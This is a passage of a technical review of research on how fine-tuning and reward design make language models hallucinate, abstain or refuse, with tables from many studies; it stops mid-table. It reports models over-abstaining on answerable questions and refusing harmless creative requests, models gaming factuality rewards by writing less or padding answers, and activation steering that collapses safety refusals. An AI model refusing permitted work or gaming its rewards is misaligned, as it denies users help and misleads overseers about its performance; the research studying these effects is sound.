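In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) proposed that a model learns a default response to questions it can't answer. During training, it can't work out the right answers to unfamiliar examples, but it can still lower its loss by learning how often each answer occurs among them. When it is later given unfamiliar questions, it produces those answers in the same proportions.

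They tested this with Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, using two training sets that differed only in their unfamiliar examples. In the first set, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, they were always B or C. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread and the second's approached half B and half C.

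On TriviaQA, the researchers compared three ways of labelling the training questions:

- With the true answer to every question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar questions, it abstained more and more instead.
- With the same number of "I don't know" labels placed at random, it abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

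The last result shows that adding examples of abstention to a dataset doesn't help much unless the examples match the gaps in the model's knowledge.

Reinforcement learning also produced default responses to unfamiliar questions. A correct answer scored 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a blind guess among four options scored −1.75 points on average. When abstaining also lost 3 points, the model learned to guess on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining had no penalty, it learned to abstain, as the guessing threshold predicts. Similarly, when all the unfamiliar answers in a reward model's training data were correct, it gave high scores to unfamiliar answers whether or not they were true.

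This is good evidence for the imitation hypothesis, at least for short answers. It also weakens Goldberg's conclusion that supervised training can't teach honesty, because the right labels changed the default behavior without any reinforcement learning.

### Why known facts get lost

The hypothesis explains guessing about unknown things better than it explains Gekhman's result, in which the models lost facts they already had. Two later studies looked for the cause.

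Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and field of study. They taught a small Qwen model about 2,000 of them through further pretraining, then fine-tuned it on questions about known and unknown people. When every fine-tuning question about universities concerned an unknown person, accuracy on universities the model had learned fell from 44% to 18%. Accuracy on the other three kinds of fact fell by only about one to two points.

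The overall share of facts new to the model mattered less than whether the fine-tuning data also included known facts of the same kind. A few unknown facts did severe damage when they were the only examples of their kind, but much less when known examples accompanied them. Adding a small file of new product names could therefore do more harm than its size suggests.

Dang and colleagues traced part of the damage to attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens. After training on questions about unknown people, the model gave less weight to the person's name and more to the rest of the question. This makes sense because an unfamiliar name doesn't help predict the answer. Penalizing changes in attention reduced the damage, but on some tests attention to names fell even further with the penalty than without it, so the explanation is incomplete.

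After the model trained on unknown facts in one reasoning task, the loss of accuracy spread to other tasks mainly through similar wording. Accuracy fell by 26 points on the original task, by 17 on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 7 on tasks with the same meaning in different words.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested three possible causes of hallucination: a learned habit of answering whether or not the model knows the answer, a shortage of storage space, and interference between similar facts. They taught a small Qwen model the countries of invented places. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes. A habit of answering or a shortage of space should do about the same damage whether the names were realistic or random.

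With a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell 39 points from its peak when the facts used realistic names, but at most 4 points when they used codes. The researchers also tested names that were partly realistic and partly random. With 10,000 new facts, the loss rose steadily from 2 points for codes to 10 for fully realistic names. The loss was larger for names that were more similar to real cities in the original model's internal representations.

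They explain this with a simple model of memory. Teaching the network that Bergadena is in Greece also changes its answer for Milan:

change in the score of "Greece" for Milan ≈ η · a · (overlap between Bergadena and Milan)

Here η is the learning rate, a depends only on the answers, and the overlap measures how similar the two names' internal representations are. The disturbance from many new facts grows with the number of facts multiplied by their average squared overlap, so a million codes can do less damage than 10,000 realistic names.

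The result is strong evidence that imitation isn't the main reason models lose known facts. It doesn't refute the hypothesis itself, because the researchers tested only places the model originally knew. A model trained on the codes might still have learned to name a country for any code. Training on unknown facts probably causes two separate problems, lost knowledge and a tendency to guess, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

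### Filtering and early stopping

Removing unknown facts from the training data prevents much of the loss in accuracy. In Gekhman's experiment, filtering left accuracy unchanged with early stopping and improved it when the model was trained until it fully fit the data, even though the filtered sets were smaller. However, a model trained on filtered data doesn't learn the new facts, and it gets no examples of what to do when it lacks an answer.

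A filter can also become outdated during training. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-7B only on "maybe known" facts. When they retested it, about 31% of the weakly known facts and 3% of the unknown ones had moved up to "maybe known" or better, although none had been in the training data. Some of this movement is noise from repeated testing. Filtering also didn't prevent all forgetting, as 21% of the highly known facts fell to a lower category. Li and colleagues used the newly accessible facts in a second round of training and mixed in some highly known ones to protect them.

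Early stopping takes less work because it doesn't require sorting the data. But Gekhman and colleagues note that it may work less well for a mixture of many tasks, each with its own best stopping point. It also ends training before the model learns most of the new facts, and the resulting model still answers every question.

Developers who want the model to learn new facts have better options. Kaplan and colleagues trained a model briefly on known facts, saved a copy, and then penalized later changes in its output probabilities relative to that copy, much like the KL penalty in RLHF. This cut the forgetting of known facts from about 15 points to 2, while the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. Dang and colleagues placed known facts at the end of training. When these made up 20% of the data, accuracy nearly matched that of a model trained only on known facts and was higher than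 when the same examples were shuffled throughout. *PRISM* (2026) adjusts the SFT loss to control how training changes the model's confidence on tokens that carry facts.

### Teaching a model to abstain

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer each training question once. In their main version, they kept the correct answer and added "I am sure" if the model had been right or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. In a variant, they replaced the answers to questions the model had got wrong with an expression of uncertainty. Unlike the variant, the main version still trains the model on unknown facts, so it could cause the interference that Kaplan and colleagues found.

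After R-Tuning, a 13-billion-parameter model declined to answer 96% of questions with false premises, compared with 6% after ordinary fine-tuning. But all of these questions were unanswerable, so a model that declined every question would have scored 100%.

Gekhman and colleagues tested the replacement method on a dataset of half known and half unknown facts. They reported accuracy on the questions each model chose to answer, which rose from 43.0% to 61.8% with early stopping. The table converts their results to shares of all questions.

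| Label for unknown facts | Correct | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer, early stopping | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| True answer, full fitting | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know", early stopping | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know", full fitting | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

With early stopping, the "I don't know" labels reduced wrong answers by about 35 points and correct answers by about 7. This is a net benefit if a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a correct answer does good. Still, roughly one in six abstentions appears to have replaced an answer that would have been correct.

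*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) found that training models to say "I don't know" made them abstain on many questions they could answer. One cause it identifies is that two questions the model represents similarly can have conflicting labels, one a real answer and the other "I don't know". Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones cause over-refusal in much the same way.

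R-Tuning tests the model only once per question, which also makes its labels less reliable. A question that the model answers correctly 60% of the time has a 40% chance of being labeled "unsure". Such questions belong to the "maybe known" category, which provided the most useful training examples in Gekhman's study. Repeated testing would produce better labels but require far more compute.

### From short answers to ordinary instruction data

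An ordinary training example is harder to classify as known or unknown than a trivia question, because one answer can contain a dozen facts and the model may know only some of them. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, where facts appear only in passing. Accuracy on known facts ended 7 points below its peak but less than 3 points below the original model. Accuracy fell much less than in the experiment that used only trivia questions. Their output penalty reduced the drop from the peak to under 2 points and slightly improved the model's instruction-following.

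Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, removed claims from training answers that the model could not reliably recall. They used about 3,500 prompts from a public collection of conversations and another small Qwen model. They asked the original model five questions about each factual claim and sampled two replies to each question. They kept a claim if the model could recall it in reply to at least two of the questions without contradicting it too often. About 79% of the claims passed. Another language model then rewrote each answer without the claims that failed, or replaced it with an abstention if too little remained.

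They compared this method, Recall Rewrite, with an earlier one called UNIT, which removes claims to which the model assigns a low probability. The table shows results for 500 biographies, which an automatic checker compared with Wikipedia. The counts of unsupported claims were calculated from the published percentages.

| | Standard SFT | UNIT | Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 5,061 | 5,043 | 2,561 |
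| Unsupported claims | about 9,000 | about 6,100 | about 2,000 |
| Abstentions | 4 | 3 | 252 |

Recall Rewrite removed more than three-quarters of the unsupported claims but also half of the supported ones. UNIT removed about a third of the unsupported claims and almost none of the supported ones. Becker and colleagues favour Recall Rewrite, partly because it does best on a score that counts every abstention as fully accurate. For a developer who wants informative answers, UNIT looks like the better choice.

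Becker and colleagues also varied the share of known claims while keeping the number of answers and abstentions in the training data fixed. The share of supported claims in the model's biographies was 52% after training with only known claims, 39.5% with half known and half unknown claims, and 39.1% with only unknown claims. Nearly all of the drop came between the first two mixes, whereas Gekhman's regression would suggest a steady decline. Abstentions fell just as abruptly, from 214 to 13 and then to 4.

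Kang's account may explain the jump. When all the factual claims are known to the model, the abstentions are the main examples of how to handle an unfamiliar request, so abstaining becomes the default. Once half the claims are unknown, the training data also include many unfamiliar requests with confident answers. If this is right, a partial filter may do little to teach abstention. The account also fits the FLAME study's finding that more factual training answers can make a model less factual, since the added facts may be new to the model.

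Needless abstention increased here too. On three sets of questions, half answerable and half not, the standard model declined 12%, 12% and 24% of the answerable ones, judging from its published scores. With Recall Rewrite, the model declined 23%, 27% and 47%. It also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, most of them requests for creative writing that didn't call for factual knowledge.

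These experiments stop after SFT, but most assistants are trained further. The developers of OLMo 3, an open model, published versions from each stage. The SFT version declined to write 9 of the 500 biographies, and the version after DPO declined 200. Becker and colleagues didn't test whether the benefits of editing the SFT data would survive this later training or add to its effects.

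## Experiments on rewards for factual accuracy

Kang and colleagues showed that, on short questions, reinforcement learning can teach a model either to guess or to abstain, depending on the reward for each outcome. Other teams have rewarded factual accuracy in biographies, quiz answers and ordinary conversation, and most report fewer errors. But a model can make fewer errors by becoming more accurate, abstaining more or just writing less, so each gain needs checking to see which of these caused it.

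### Biographies and helpfulness

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao et al., 2024) measured factual accuracy and helpfulness on the same models. It measured accuracy with FActScore, a program that splits a text into claims, such as a person's birthplace or job, and checks each against a source such as Wikipedia. The score is the percentage of correct claims. The original version also penalizes texts with fewer than ten claims. *FLAME* dropped that penalty but reported the number of correct and incorrect claims, which shows whether a model is making fewer claims.

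They tested Llama 2 70B on biographies of 183 people. The last two columns are averages per biography.

| | FActScore | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, prompted with examples | 53.1 | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| After SFT on human answers | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| After further preference training for instruction following | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| FLAME | 47.9 | 25.9 | 28.5 |

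The ordinary recipe (the third row) lowered the model's score by 11 points. Its biographies grew longer, with about nine more true claims and 21 more false ones. FLAME kept the extra true claims and avoided about a third of the extra false ones, but it still scored below the pretrained model. On 805 general instructions, a GPT-4 judge preferred FLAME's answers to the ordinary recipe's 51.2% of the time, so the improvement in accuracy did not visibly reduce helpfulness.

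The recipe grew out of a pilot study in which training on better-sourced answers made a model less accurate. Lin and colleagues gave the smaller Llama 2 7B a search tool, which raised the FActScore of its biographies from 39.1 to 55.4. They then used these biographies as training answers for the same model without the tool. After SFT it scored 35.7, compared with 37.9 after SFT on biographies it had written unaided. A model trained with DPO to prefer the sourced biographies to the unaided ones scored only 23.5, with 35 wrong claims per biography. When both sides of each comparison came from the unaided model and were ranked by FActScore, the result was 41.6. The sourced answers probably contained facts the model had never learned, which is the problem Gekhman's experiment isolated.

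FLAME therefore avoids training the model on outside facts. The model first sorts instructions by whether they call for factual answers. For those that do, SFT uses the pretrained model's own answers instead of human ones. DPO then uses two sets of comparisons, one for instruction following and one for accuracy, as judged by a checker with access to documents. On biographies, the new SFT answers account for most of the gain, since a model trained on them scored 46.3 with only the instruction-following comparisons. On two other sets of factual questions, the accuracy comparisons account for about two-thirds of the gain.

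Lin and colleagues used DPO as a substitute for reinforcement learning, so their checker graded only a fixed batch of answers.

### When only the correct answer counts

Developers of reasoning models often use reinforcement learning with a simple automatic reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Many use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without PPO's value function. The policy writes a group of answers to each question, and each answer gets an advantage:

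advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

As in PPO, training favours answers with a positive advantage. Suppose a group of four contains one correct answer, two wrong ones and one "I don't know". The correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others has −0.58, so training discourages the abstention as much as the errors. If the group contains no correct answer, every advantage is zero and nothing changes, so this reward never encourages abstention.

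Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how much this training reduces models' willingness to abstain from unanswerable questions. They used PPO with a reward for correct answers to train four models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition maths problems. They then asked the models questions that have no answer and told them to reply "I don't know" if they did not know. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. After training, none of the four models abstained on more than 16% of the questions in any of the three test sets.

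The remedy was to replace 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and reward abstention on those. OpenAI's o3-mini made the unanswerable problems from ordinary ones, for example by deleting a number that the solution needs. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 85% of the unanswerable word problems, but its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on school maths and from 57% to 50% on a set of 40 competition problems. The smallest model abstained on only 4% of the unanswerable word problems, and its competition score fell from 57% to 47%.

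Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also abstained on 99% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. Shi and colleagues conclude that training on maths taught models to recognize the limits of their knowledge in general. It is hard to tell whether this is right, because they did not test ordinary factual questions that have answers, and a model that abstains on everything except maths would get the same result. The remedy also leaves models an incentive to guess on hard problems that have a solution, where abstention still earns nothing.

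A reward for the final answer also ignores the reasoning before it, so a model can invent a step, reach the right answer and receive full credit. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, give three further reasons why such training could increase hallucination:

- When correct answers are rare, most attempts teach nothing and the occasional success causes a large jump. If 1% of attempts succeed, the size of the updates varies by about ten times their average.
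- The policy has to keep trying varied answers to find the correct one, and varied answers include more inventions.
- A policy that always gives the same wrong answer always earns zero, so it gets no signal to change.

The first and third arguments explain why training might fail to remove an error, but not why it would add new ones. The second is plausible but not proven. The treatment of abstention seems a more direct explanation, at least for questions where the model could have said it didn't know.

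Li and Ng also compared six pairs of models with and without training in long reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 answered 45% of TruthfulQA's questions truthfully, compared with 53% for DeepSeek-V3. But four of the six reasoning models had learned by SFT on R1's outputs, so those pairs provide little evidence about reinforcement learning. On HaluEval, another test, one of these four models chose the right answer out of two only 12% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so something other than missing knowledge must have lowered its score, perhaps a failure to answer in the expected format.

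One method checks every sentence of the model's reasoning against Wikipedia passages. Training then encourages sentences that the passages support, even when the final answer is wrong, and discourages sentences that they contradict, even when the final answer is right. Training on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 maths problems in this way raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 48% to 83% on HaluEval and from 36% to 76% on a maths test. HaluEval requires a choice between two answers, so declining to answer can't explain the gain there. Training on the same data with only the final-answer reward led to lower scores on both tests.

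### Giving abstention its own score

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed the reward to +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Abstentions now have a positive advantage in a group that otherwise contains only errors, and a negative advantage in one that otherwise contains only correct answers.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B on one set of factual questions and tested it on four, with and without retrieved documents. The table gives the average percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, in that order. R-Tuning here uses the label "I don't know" only for questions the model got wrong in all 256 attempts.

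| | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 |
| SFT | 24.8 / 75.2 / 0 | 41.1 / 58.9 / 0 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 / 33.5 / 46.6 | 40.1 / 48.8 / 11.1 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 |
| Three-way reward | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |

Without documents, the three-way reward did not add any correct answers, but the model learned to abstain, mostly on questions it would otherwise have got wrong. It attempted 52% of the questions instead of 85%. If it had skipped questions at random, its correct answers would have dropped to about 19%. With documents, the model trained on the three-way reward answered more questions correctly than before training, but the correct-only reward led to a larger gain. Compared with the correct-only reward, the three-way reward produced about 8 fewer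 correct answers and 29 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions.

The training preserved skills outside the training data. Llama solved 83.0% of the GSM8K school maths problems before this training and 84.6% after it, whereas the R-Tuning version abstained on 91% of them.

Wei and colleagues also varied the score for abstaining. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1 and abstaining scores a, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model's chance of being right exceeds (1 + a)/2. These results come from the test questions of the benchmark used for training, with documents provided to the model.

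| Score for abstaining | Guess pays above | Correct | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model's behaviour changed in the direction the theory predicts. Wei and colleagues call zero the best reward for abstention because it gives the largest gap between correct and wrong answers. But that measure also gives abstentions zero points, so it favours the model trained with that reward. If each abstention counts as half a point, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores higher, with 51.6 against 49.2.

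Small models can react much more sharply. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained a 2-billion-parameter Granite model on multiple-choice medical questions. The model never abstained when abstaining scored −0.5, but it abstained 78% of the time at 0 and always at 0.3. Granite originally got 47% of the questions right. If it couldn't tell which ones, a guess would score 0.47 − 0.53 = −0.06 on average, so always abstaining would be the better policy even at a score of 0. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model still answered most questions at 0.3. Its errors fell from 32.5% to 10.3% of questions, and its correct answers fell from 67.5% to 48%. The test had only about 100 questions, so these figures are rough.

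On open-ended maths, Granite almost never abstained before training, and reinforcement learning alone did not change this. GRPO can reward abstention only if at least one response in the sampled group abstains. Jha and colleagues got the model to abstain by first running SFT with some "I don't know" labels, but it then gave many fewer correct answers.

### Rewards that depend on what the model knows

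The three-way reward treats every question alike. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that this creates an "abstention trap". Early in training, most of the groups that affect abstention contain errors and abstentions but no correct answer, so the model learns to abstain before it learns to recall what it knows. In their runs with the smallest batches, the model soon abstained on every question. All responses then received the same reward, so learning stopped.

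KARL uses the group of answers to each question to estimate whether the model can answer it correctly. If at least one answer is correct, correct answers score +1 and both errors and abstentions score −1. If none is correct, abstentions score +1 and errors −1. In the first stage of training, half the questions instead use a reward for correct answers only, so that the model keeps attempting answers. In the second stage, all questions use KARL's reward.

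The researchers trained two models on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and reran the three-way reward for comparison. The figures are again percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0 | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0 |
| Three-way reward | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 |
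| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 |

KARL made both models slightly more accurate than prompting did, but most of the drop in errors came from the models abstaining. KARL gave Llama 7.8 more correct answers and 5.2 more wrong ones per 100 questions than the three-way reward did. That is an improvement unless an error does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. For Qwen, KARL gave 14.4 more correct answers and 19.1 more wrong ones, which lowers that threshold to 0.75, so a developer who cares a lot about errors might well prefer the three-way reward.

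The extra errors make sense given how KARL determines what a model knows. One correct answer in a group, even a lucky guess, is enough to make abstaining count as a mistake. In a group of eight where the other seven answers are all attempts, abstaining scores +1 only if all seven are wrong. Guessing therefore has the higher expected reward once the model's chance of being right exceeds about 20%, compared with 50% under the three-way reward.

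According to the paper's abstract, the second stage turns errors into abstentions "without sacrificing accuracy". In the ablation, however, adding the second stage to the first cut Llama's wrong answers by 15 percentage points, from 31.4%, and its correct answers by 8 points, from 50.6%.

KARL preserved other skills better than the three-way reward did. Llama's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 64.3% to 62.5% with KARL. It fell to 53.4% with the three-way reward, mostly because that model abstained on 28% of the tasks. Both rewards slightly improved Llama's school maths.

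Gao and colleagues found that the three-way reward reduced correct answers much more than its inventors had found. On Natural Questions without documents, Qwen's share of correct answers fell 11 points in their rerun but only about 4 in Wei's experiment. The gap may be due to the two teams training on different questions, or to Gao's team tuning a rival's method less carefully than its own. The collapse at small batch sizes, though, suggests that the method is sensitive to its settings.

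Other designs set the abstention score by the difficulty of the question. *TIAR* (2026) is meant to adapt to difficulty without a manually chosen level of risk. For agents that search the web, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) starts from an abstention reward of 1 − p, where p is the model's estimated chance of success, and scales it by a "courage" factor. Before scaling, abstaining earns 0.8 when p = 0.2 and 0.1 when p = 0.9. The method also lowers the reward when the agent starts to abstain too much.

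A model can give fewer wrong answers solely by abstaining more often. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model for facts in its reasoning that a knowledge base supports. It also gave the model 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for abstaining and −1 for an error. On 300 questions from SimpleQA, wrong answers fell from 78% to 58% and abstentions rose from 20% to 41%. The model answered five questions correctly both before and after training. Abstaining is still right for a model that knows so little. With these scores, it should have abstained on nearly every question, because guessing scores better on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 67%.

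### All or nothing for long answers

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used a binary reward for factual accuracy. A checking model compared the whole answer with passages from web pages and gave 1 if it found no contradiction and 0 if it found any. This is cruder than the obvious reward, the share of claims that are correct, because a biography or a piece of advice can be partly right. "I don't know" also earned 1 because it contradicts nothing.

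They applied this reward to two Qwen3 reasoning models that had already finished their normal training. The baselines included a graded reward (the share of claims that the documents support) and a general judge scoring overall quality from 0 to 10. SFT and DPO used the model's own answers, ranked by the share of correct claims. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter model. AlpacaEval tests general helpfulness, and the last column averages ten tests of skills, including maths and coding.

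| | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | Ten skill tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| SFT | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| General judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| Graded reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

Training against the general judge made long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised that judge's score by only 0.1. The graded reward improved factual accuracy but made answers less helpful, because the model learned to add true but irrelevant claims and to answer in generalities. The all-or-nothing reward produced the fewest errors and preserved the model's skills. However, the researchers stopped training whenever a skill test score fell by more than 10%, so the skill scores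 are not a completely independent check.

After training, the model's biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims it dropped were false. On PopQA, it abstained 55% of the time, and its correct answers fell from about 20% of questions to 18%. When the prompt required an answer, its accuracy was the same as before training. The model had become much better at choosing which facts to state, but had not learned new ones.

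This good result depends on the KL penalty. Suppose each claim in an answer has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others. An answer with 20 claims is entirely correct 36% of the time and one with 10 claims 60% of the time, so halving the length raises the average all-or-nothing reward by two-thirds. The graded reward would average 0.95 in both cases. The all-or-nothing reward gives no credit for useful detail, and when Chen and colleagues tested a weak penalty of β = 0.001, the model learned to give short, uninformative answers. Tripling β prevented this. Yet the main run with the larger model used 0.001, so the safe value probably has to be found separately for each model.

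Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, had less success with an all-or-nothing reward. Their reward is stricter because an answer fails if any factual sentence lacks support, even if no source contradicts it. To measure what the answers left out, they also had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash write a checklist of points that a good answer to each question should cover. The table shows Qwen3-4B's results on questions about a supplied document, averaged over two judges.

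| | Answers with every sentence supported | Checklist covered | Factual sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44% | 60% | 9.5 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 81% | 43% | 4.6 |
| Checklist reward only | 25% | 85% | 28.4 |
| Mixed reward | 58% | 75% | 15.4 |

Much of the rise from 44% to 81% comes from shorter responses. If all sentences were equally reliable and independent, the original model would reach about 67% just by writing 4.6 sentences instead of 9.5. Responses also got shorter on tasks where facts hardly matter. In creative writing, the model's win rate against a fixed opponent fell from 21% to 11%.

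The mixed reward gives a weight of 0.5 to the all-or-nothing check, 0.4 to the checklist and 0.1 to a comparison with the original model's answer. Because these scores are added together, an answer with one unsupported sentence can still earn credit for what it covers. With the mixed reward, 58% of answers passed the all-or-nothing check, compared with 81% under the all-or-nothing reward, but the answers were more than three times as long. On the same rough assumption, about 96.5% of their sentences had support, compared with 95.6% under the all-or-nothing reward and 91.7% for the original model. The creative-writing win rate rose to 29%. The mixed reward looks clearly better for a product that has to give full answers, although someone has to produce a checklist for every training question.

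None of these rewards helped Qwen write biographies from memory. After training with any of them, fewer than 1% of its biographies contained only supported sentences. Wang and colleagues attribute this to missing knowledge, which this kind of training does not supply.

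## Side effects between safety training and truthfulness

Researchers usually test a new training method on the behaviour it should change and on a few general skills. They may not check whether a model trained to refuse harmful requests now answers fewer factual questions, or whether a model trained to be more truthful still refuses harmful requests. Several teams have run these checks, and some have looked inside the networks to find out why training one behaviour changes another.

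### General preferences and specific tests

*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) trained four pretrained models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Each model went through SFT on the preferred answers, then either PPO or DPO. The table shows relative changes, averaged over the models and both algorithms.

| | Average change | Stage mainly responsible |
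|---|---|---|
| Agreement with stereotypes | +150% | SFT |
| Correct answers on TruthfulQA | −25% | SFT |
| Leaks of private details from the conversation | +12% | PPO or DPO |
| Failures to recognize immoral acts | −31% | Both stages |
| Toxic language | Little net change | SFT raised it slightly, PPO and DPO lowered it |

The rise in agreement with stereotypes and the improvement in ethics may both result from the model simply learning to answer "yes" more often. The stereotype test counted how often a model said it agreed with a prejudiced statement. The ethics test described only immoral acts and asked whether each was against human morality, so "yes" was always correct. Li and colleagues suspect that sycophancy explains the stereotype result.

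To trace the changes to the training data, they estimated the influence of each training example z on a test example z′:

influence = −∇L(z′) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The formula estimates how the loss on z′ would change if z counted slightly more in training. H is far too large to compute for a language model, so the researchers used an approximation, and for PPO they applied it to the reward model. They then picked out training examples that looked harmful to a human reader, and the scores mostly agreed with that judgement. This makes the method plausible, but the scores are estimates. A firmer test would be to remove the suspect examples and retrain, but the method is designed to avoid the cost of retraining.

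The toxicity result has a simpler explanation. SFT imitates the preferred answers, including the toxic ones, while PPO and DPO favour the less toxic answer in most pairs. An automatic detector rated 5.7% of the preferred answers highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones.

Li and colleagues expected larger models to behave in the same way, because earlier work had found that larger models were not inherently more trustworthy on the tests where RLHF worsened results. This evidence is weak because it compares models of different sizes, not the same model before and after training. In Bai and colleagues' study, RLHF on this kind of data raised large models' TruthfulQA scores. But their recipe left out SFT on the preferred answers, the stage that caused most of the decline in Li and colleagues' study, so the difference may not be due to size.

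Later evidence on size is indirect. *Abstain-R1* (2026) found that larger instruction-tuned models did not steadily improve at abstaining, and that a 3-billion-parameter model trained to abstain could match much larger ones. Size alone therefore doesn't seem to make models abstain reliably, but these findings provide little evidence about whether RLHF makes large models less truthful.

### Truthfulness edits that weakened refusal

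Developers can also make a model more truthful without retraining it, by changing its activations, the thousands of numbers that represent the text at each layer. In a technique called steering, researchers add a fixed list of numbers, or direction, to the activations while the model writes. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) tested two published methods that alter activations to make Llama 3 8B more truthful. Both worked, but they also made the model comply with more harmful requests.

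They then trained a tiny addition to the network to give wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, which gave them a "hallucination direction". The table shows what happened when they steered the model away from this direction with increasing strength. AdvBench and StrongReject are sets of harmful requests.

| Steering strength | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA | 14.4% | 15.6% | 20.2% | 23.0% | 26.1% |
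| Unsafe answers on AdvBench | 0.8% | 2.2% | 27.9% | 68.7% | 74.8% |
| Unsafe answers on StrongReject | 0.3% | 2.8% | 40.9% | 61.3% | 66.5% |

A small gain in truthfulness came with little loss of safety, but refusals collapsed when the gains were larger. Part of that collapse could come from the strength of the steering rather than its direction. Steering equally strongly in a random direction would test this.

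Mahmoud and colleagues looked for the cause in the attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They switched heads off one at a time and found that some supported both false answers and refusals. Suppressing 20 of these shared heads made the model much more likely to comply with harmful requests.

Their remedy protects refusal during fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into simpler features, to separate refusal from hallucination in the shared heads. At each training step, they removed the part of the update that would alter the refusal features.

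After fine-tuning on common-sense questions, the protected model gave unsafe answers to 0.6% of AdvBench's requests, compared with 2.9% for a model that had the usual lightweight fine-tuning, a difference of only about a dozen answers. When the researchers added harmful examples to the training data, the gap widened to 4% against 55%. The protected model learned the common-sense task just as well in both cases, and its TruthfulQA score rose slightly. But the researchers did not apply the remedy to the truthfulness edits that had weakened refusal.

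Hallucination can also be reduced without changing the model's weights. *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (2024) found that measures of a model's uncertainty could flag wrong answers and, in models trained with RLHF, unsafe ones. Withholding the flagged answers can reduce both hallucinations and unsafe responses.

### Training a model to decline for two reasons

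Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, studied the interaction with ordinary SFT. They used one dataset to teach abstention and another to teach safety refusals. The safety data was also meant to prevent needless refusals of harmless requests. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| | Original | Abstention only | Safety only | Abstention, then safety | Safety, then abstention |
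|---|---|---|---|---|---|
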